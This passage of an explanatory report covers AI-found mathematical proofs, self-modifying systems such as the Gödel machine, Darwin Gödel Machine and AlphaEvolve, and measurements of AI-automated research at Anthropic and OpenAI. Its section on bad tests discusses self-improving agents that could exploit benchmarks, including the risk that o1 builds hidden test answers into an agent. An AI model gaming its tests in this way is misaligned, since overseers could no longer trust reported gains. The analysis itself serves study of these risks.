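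Lean's check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof, but when Quanta reported on it, someone still had to make sure that the statement in the code was equivalent to the real problem. A second claim, about the harder case with no outside force, is less certain. Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on it on 20 November. The Hindustan Times reported in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had yet to release, and in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* that nobody outside the team had checked the proof.

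### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. One result was progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that it would have won a human "an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported.

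The figure of 4,000 is useful because companies seldom disclose their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI successes are announced but failures aren't, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Here there was roughly one group of results for every eleven problems, which still isn't a success rate because a group may cover several problems and some results are only partial progress.

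Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, explains how much of the release had been checked by 12 November. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and OpenAI had retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to rely on the code. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems that have it does not even state the paper's main theorem. In a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

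Human referees can't easily make up for the missing code. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems its contributors have solved but not published, needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three reading each. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports. A company can generate proofs faster than specialists can read them, so adding more AI mathematicians would only lengthen the queue of proofs waiting to be checked.

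Lean can relieve this bottleneck if the checks are thorough. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that translating all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible would be more likely to do lasting damage than to create something useful.

### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. It states that all the inputs for which the function is zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he and Anthropic's Claude had produced.

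The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, which matters because Lean itself has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

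Outsiders have therefore checked this proof much more thoroughly than they have most of OpenAI's manuscripts. James Maynard of the University of Oxford gave it a 98 or 99% chance of being correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize.

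Generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, for far longer than the ten years of the expert-group test. The proof came out of about six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". One mathematician with an AI system has thus done what the field could not, but it is unknown how well Claude would have done without him.

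Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand the proof. Almost everyone had expected the hypothesis to be true, and Maynard said mathematicians really wanted to know why. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author could not fully explain. The number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Until someone explains the ideas behind the proof, mathematicians can rely on the result but can't use the proof's methods elsewhere. It is also too early to say whether those methods are new.

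### Who chooses the questions

AI systems have now proved or disproved several conjectures that mathematicians cared about and had tried to settle for decades. But mathematicians also decide which questions to ask, invent the concepts for stating them and develop theories that others can use, so these results don't show that AI outperforms the mathematical community. People posed all the problems described here. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement of a crucial lemma, a smaller result used to prove a theorem, is often much harder than proving it.

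Litt's remark partly favours the machines, because a long proof needs many lemmas and Astra had to find its own during the Erdős test. An AI might also be good at choosing a subject, but solving problems that other people chose can't show that. No checker can tell whether a choice of subject was good, and mathematicians may take decades to agree.

Mathematicians are meanwhile adopting the same tools. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. This raises the standard for the next model, as in Go. But in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. That would also hold back AI systems.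 If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept their method private, OpenAI's agents would have had to discover it themselves.

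## Programs that modify themselves

Computers can now find and check difficult proofs. A program might also use proofs to improve itself, by changing its own code only after proving that the new version will do better. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out how a program could do this.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and may be quite bad at it. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the computer, the machine's own code and its environment. A further axiom defines the machine's utility *u*, the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life:

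*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present time *t*, and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present code)

When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that keeps its present code goes on searching and may find a better rewrite later. The value of keeping the code includes that chance, so the machine changes itself only if it can prove that changing now is better than waiting. The proof must also account for the effect on every later rewrite. The machine would therefore reject a change that raised immediate rewards but damaged its ability to search, if the long-run loss exceeded the gain.

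Such proofs are rarely available. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will miss some real improvements, however much computing power it has. In practice, proofs are also hard to find because most useful changes to an AI system alter how it behaves in a world that nobody can describe with axioms. By contrast, as Schmidhuber points out, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, because the subroutine still computes the same thing.

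Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. An extra tool for testing programs may help the agent or confuse it, depending on how the model was trained and what the task is. Proving that the tool helps would require predicting how a huge neural network will respond to it in tasks that nobody has seen yet, and even a better theorem prover would lack the axioms needed for such a proof.

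Schmidhuber was not worried by the limits of proof, because he thought humans couldn't do much either where no proof exists. But engineers constantly adopt changes they can't prove to be improvements, because the changes worked when they tried them.

### What there is to change

Several parts of an AI system could be improved, and one round of improvement takes far longer for some than for others. The table gives rough times.

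| What changes | Example | Who makes the change | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | A better tool for editing files | People or the AI itself | An hour to a day |
| Weights | More practice on problems with checkable answers | A training program, usually written by people | Hours to months |
| Training method | Faster code for the calculations | People, increasingly with AI | A new training run |
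| Data | Solutions written by an earlier model | AI, with people selecting | A new training run |
| Chips | A simpler circuit | Engineers, sometimes with AI | A year or more |

An AI modifies itself only when it changes its own code, weights or surrounding software. The other changes it makes mostly benefit a successor. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI already improves its successors' training data, because models that reason at length before answering produce text useful for training later models.

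Software is the quickest part of an AI system to change. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a system that revises the guidance and skills it gives to coding agents, in rounds that take 40 to 60 minutes each. But better software can only help a model make fuller use of the abilities it already has.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started it with a single coding agent, made up of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Python program with two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has four steps:

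1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It prefers agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
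4. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is the fraction of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks but already has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. So does an agent that solves only a fifth and has none. This keeps the system from putting all its effort into the current leader.

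After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file, to replace one passage without rewriting the rest, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

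The result was about as good as the best verified open-source agent on SWE-bench, but worse than the best commercial ones. On Polyglot it easily beat Aider, a tool that human developers had tested against that benchmark for about a year. So the system matched or passed some of the public software that people had written to run around a model. But the model itself, Claude, came from human civilization, and its weights did not change during the run.

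Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

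In the third row, the system still searches for better agents, but the agents it finds never do the modifying. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so ordinary search accounts for most of the improvement and self-modification for perhaps 11 points. Some of those 11 points may come from greater spending, since the full system cost about $22,000 for a two-week run and the version without self-modification cost about $10,000. The archive mattered more than self-modification, because without the archive one bad change could spoil everything that followed.

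The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the benchmarks, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, or o1 and its instructions. On SWE-bench, the software it discovered carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 59.5% with it and 19.0% with the original software. On Polyglot, the software found for one model raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little over one point each.

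### Getting better at getting better

Yudkowsky distinguishes between a product and the process that improves it. A system can become much better at programming without becoming any better at finding improvements. If it gains ten points in the first month, five in the second and two in the third, it is still getting better at tasks, but more slowly each month. An intelligence explosion requires the gains from earlier rounds of improvement to make later rounds faster.

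Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that a coding agent's ability to code and its ability to modify itself largely coincide, because modifying its own code is a coding task. This is reasonable up to a point, but fixing a known error in software differs from deciding which change to an AI system is worth trying, and o1 did much of the deciding in their experiment.

Some evidence suggests that the agents got better at making changes. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. But the version without an archive also modified itself, and its figure was also only 32.5%. The gains with a fixed modifier soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Self-modification may therefore have helped the search continue to make progress as difficulty increased, but the search did not clearly accelerate.

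A more direct test would be to give the modifiers from the first and eightieth rounds the same unimproved agent and the same budget, and compare how fast each improves it. If the later modifier were faster, and used that advantage to build a modifier that was faster by a still larger margin, the process would be compounding.

### AlphaEvolve and one percent of a training run

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has improved parts of the process that produces the language models it uses. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). People supply a program, mark the sections that may change and write a function that scores the results. Gemini models then propose edits, other computers run and score the edited programs, and the good ones go into a database that the models draw on for further edits.

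AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels reduces the total for 4×4 matrices to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that also works for ordinary numbers and needs 204 additions and other quick operations.

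The saving in Gemini's training came from a separate result. A computer has to split a large matrix into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found better ways to do this. According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, the new code was on average 23% faster than code based on experts' rules. Novikov says in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that this code, called a kernel, saved 1% of the whole training run.

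These two percentages imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that, and further savings would have to come from other parts of the process.

A saving of 1% does not compound by itself. If a faster kernel cuts training from 100 days to 99, training the next model with the same kernel also takes 99 days, not 98. The saving can speed up further research, but only slightly. Even if all AI research became 1% faster, which is a generous assumption, engineers who would have needed a year to find the next 1% saving would find it less than four days sooner.

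If better algorithms triple efficiency each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, AlphaEvolve's kernel matched about three days of the field's normal progress. A hundred savings of 1% would reduce training time by almost two-thirds, which would be very valuable. But if AlphaEvolve kept finding them at the same rate, the improvements would accumulate without progress speeding up.

AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so a stronger form of feedback is possible. If it helped make Gemini more capable, not just cheaper to train, it would become better at finding the next improvement. The 1% saving has little effect of this kind because it allows only slightly more training.

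Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that the next generation of the company's AI chips contains a circuit that AlphaEvolve designed. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months. Time savings like this matter more for recursive self-improvement than the 1% does, because they shorten the research itself. Both examples come from the company, however, and are presumably among its best. Engineers still have to choose such problems, write the scoring functions and manufacture the chips.

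AlphaEvolve can also work on search methods. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), it rewrote a separate search program rather than itself. That program looks for tighter limits on how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Each candidate version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor.

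### The successors of 2026

Later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine are designed to change parts that the original left fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses each parent agent by estimating how productive all its descendants will be. This estimate is a better guide than the agent's own score, because an agent that is mediocre at programming may make changes that lead to excellent agents much later.

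Hyperagents may be the most ambitious successor because its agents can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it and a related system, Gödel Agent, with gains in more than one domain. If a system improves its modification procedure while working on programming tasks, and the new procedure also works better in another field, the system has probably learned something general about making improvements. But this could happen only once. The decisive sign would be a series of rounds in which each better procedure finds the next one sooner, with the same computing power and underlying model.

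*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds no convincing example of this among deployed systems. It distinguishes weak recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at tasks within a fixed framework, from the strong kind, in which it also gets better at improving. It places virtually all current language models and agents in the weak category. This judgment partly reflects what researchers have managed to measure. A laboratory might be keeping a faster self-improvement loop private, but nothing in the published design of these systems guarantees one.

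### Bad tests and plateaus

Without proofs, a self-modifying system depends on tests to judge its changes. If a benchmark rewards something other than real ability, each round may make the system better at exploiting the benchmark. Researchers can easily create this danger by accident. In the SWE-bench experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1's instructions included the hidden tests for a task the agent had failed, so o1 could have suggested building the answer into the agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this. Hand inspection becomes less practical as systems make more changes and their code becomes harder to follow.

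Letting the AI judge its own work is often worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite experiments in which language models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, such as the result of a game of Go, the revisions often made the reasoning worse. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another successor, lets its evaluators develop along with its agents, which might postpone the point at which the agents have learned all they can from a fixed test. But someone then has to check whether the changes to the evaluators are improvements.

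Models that train on the output of earlier models face a different problem, called model collapse. Rare but important patterns gradually disappear from the data, so each generation learns from a narrower sample than the last. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite research in which larger training sets stopped improving models when even a tiny share of the data was generated. The risk is serious when unchecked generated text gets into the training data. It is smaller for solutions that a proof checker or a working program has confirmed, though correct solutions can still lack variety.

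### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think there may be a deeper reason for these plateaus. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that a machine below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. They propose a similar threshold for AI, at which a system can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. The system could then simulate itself with a proposed change and judge the result before making the change.

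A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can have access to its own description. A simple example is a program that prints its own source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a self-improving program that simulates itself, and show that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine under certain conditions. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that the models have some ability to monitor their own reasoning but lack full access to their own workings.

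They acknowledge that Kleene's theorem doesn't show where today's models stand, and they present the threshold as a hypothesis. The threshold may be a poor guide to what matters in practice. A company could give a model a file with all its own weights, but the model would probably learn little from reading billions of numbers. A system also may not need a complete description of itself to improve. Human researchers have made science far more productive without understanding their own brains, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by looking at its code and its failures. The threshold is more plausible as a condition for an AI that improves itself alone, without experiments or anyone else's judgment.

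### Building a successor instead

An AI could design a better AI without modifying itself. Good's argument required only that a machine could design better machines. AI companies generally keep the old model working while they train a new one, so they can discard the new one if it is worse. The older system can study its successor from outside by measuring what it does and running experiments on it, and neither system needs a complete description of itself.

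Building separate successors also allows much larger changes. A coding agent that rewrites its tools is still limited by its model, whereas a new model can have a different design, more training data and abilities the old one lacked. But each round takes much longer, since each successor needs a training run and perhaps new chips. In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the state of the field as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*.

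Self-modification is not necessary for AI to surpass human civilization. An AI that never changed its own code could do so through its successors, if each was better at research than the last and the gains did not shrink too quickly. Self-modification is also not sufficient, since a program can rewrite itself indefinitely without getting past the limits of its model or its tests. Its main advantage is speed. An agent that can improve its tools in hours may do more useful research before the next training run begins, and that research could make the next model better.

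## AI research done by AI inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their existing models for much of the work of building new ones, and both have published figures on this work. In one test, a Claude model made a training program run 52 times faster, but Anthropic overall seems to be improving its models only about twice as fast as before. An intelligence explosion would depend on the overall pace, because speeding up one task helps only to the extent that it speeds up the research as a whole.

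### Tasks with a score

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks, so it rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

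As Anthropic points out, the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so it doesn't mean that the company can train its own models 52 times faster. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for real training runs, which helps explain why AlphaEvolve's kernel saved Google only 1% of training time. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, or with a person, on the same program. Like Go, it has a clear score, and each attempt is quick.

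In a more open-ended project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

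Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

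The models had an advantage here, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human went wrong. At another 127 moments, when the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would win about 42% overall. The improvement between models is therefore better evidence than the 64% score, though it still relies on one Claude model's evaluation of another.

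### Eighty percent of the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts only the merged lines that it can attribute to Claude, which leaves out some that Claude wrote. Other programs generated some of the rest automatically, so people probably wrote only part of the remainder. Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

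The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase means for research (Kwa, 2026). If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model he used suggests that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

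But research also involves reading, planning and discussion. If researchers used to spend half their time on this other work, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of it, they could at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time at all. A reader made this point when Kwa posted his argument on the forum LessWrong. By the same reasoning, output could rise eightfold only if coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of their time. If it took up less, researchers must now be doing less other work per line, and some of the additional code may be worth less to them.

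AI clearly writes some code that nobody would have written before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic did not gain four years of progress, because it probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long. In a survey, METR (2026) therefore asked AI users separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made what they produced.

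### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI makes eight weeks of the work ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other two stay as they are, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and is about 3.6 times faster overall. In general, if a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

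times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time affected | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 100 times | 16.8 times |

The first column is a share of working time, so Anthropic's figure of 80% for merged code doesn't belong there. If writing code used to take 30% of a project's time, coding ten times faster would make the whole project only 1.4 times faster.

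The formula also shows that, in the ten-week example, further improvement would help most in the slow part, because the two unchanged weeks make up 71% of the remaining time. If AI made the fast part another ten times faster, the project would still take almost 2.1 weeks. Doubling the speed of the slow part instead would reduce the total to 1.8 weeks.

Anthropic says that as its staff merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Judging by a test on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Employees also have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Even without these limits, researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas.

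### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates pieces of research work, not only coding, on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

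By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August research, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records and used its own models to rate them. If Claude overestimates how much of a task an AI did, the index will be too high. The ratings could also shift if employees described their work differently. Anthropic believes other companies could produce the same measure from their own data and have a third party validate it.

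Even if the ratings are accurate, the figure could have risen from under 1% to 26% without Claude doing 26 times as much. If many tasks were already close to AL4, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level within a few months.

The index also doesn't measure speed, but one can estimate what speedup it might imply by assuming that its percentages are shares of working time. If Claude made the 26% of work it leads ten times as fast and the 64% in which it collaborates 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% didn't change, research as a whole would be about 1.8 times as fast. If the work Claude leads became a hundred times as fast, that figure would rise only to 1.9. In this example, the overall speedup depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the work that people still direct closely.

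### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI judges that it has met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produce is high-level planning.

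By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours each uses three agent-workdays, even if every agent fails. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

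OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Among tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Naam, who had used Intel as an example of feedback without an explosion, judged in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, and outsiders don't have the task records needed to settle the matter. Both could be right if agents improved on routine requests but not on the hardest research problems.

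OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have helped, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. That month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the following week. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, so more computing power would probably have let them do more even without better agents.

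### What researchers report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had effectively sped up research staff by about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for engineering work alone.

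By October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model were reporting that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

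Better evidence would come from experiments in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without. But METR (2026) has found such experiments increasingly hard to run. More and more developers refuse to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Among those who do take part, 30% to 50% hold back some tasks because they don't want to do them without AI. The experiments therefore miss many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. As a result, they probably underestimate its effect, while the polls probably overestimate it.

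### The pace of a whole company

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less confident. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2 times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. Anthropic still did not claim that AI had caused a sustained doubling of progress.

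The most thorough outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

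METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The pace of progress has risen by 90%, and 80% of that rise is about 70 percentage points, so on METR's central figures AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This effect is large but short of a doubling, which agrees fairly well with what Anthropic had said in public.

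Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving more at these than at other work. Taking the interviews and internal data into account as well, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

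Outsiders can't check this judgment properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

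The doubling refers to people and AI working together. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that AI working fully on its own would soon contribute more. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the models would fail the human-contribution test even inside a company that specializes in building AI.

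A single doubling of the pace would also not be an intelligence explosion, which would require the factor to keep rising as the models improve. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers are not confident in that finding and changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

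## The estimate that a year of AI progress could take five weeks

METR judges that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic by October 2026, with people still directing the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI does all of the research, the pace could reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

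The report came out on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they all wrote in a personal capacity. They call the evidence preliminary, and the estimate holds only if AI has fully automated AI research, the returns to research stay at their estimated level, and no other bottleneck appears.

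### Millions of copies

Chan and colleagues first estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, per day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models averaged about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Because a day's research could take ten times more or fewer tokens, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

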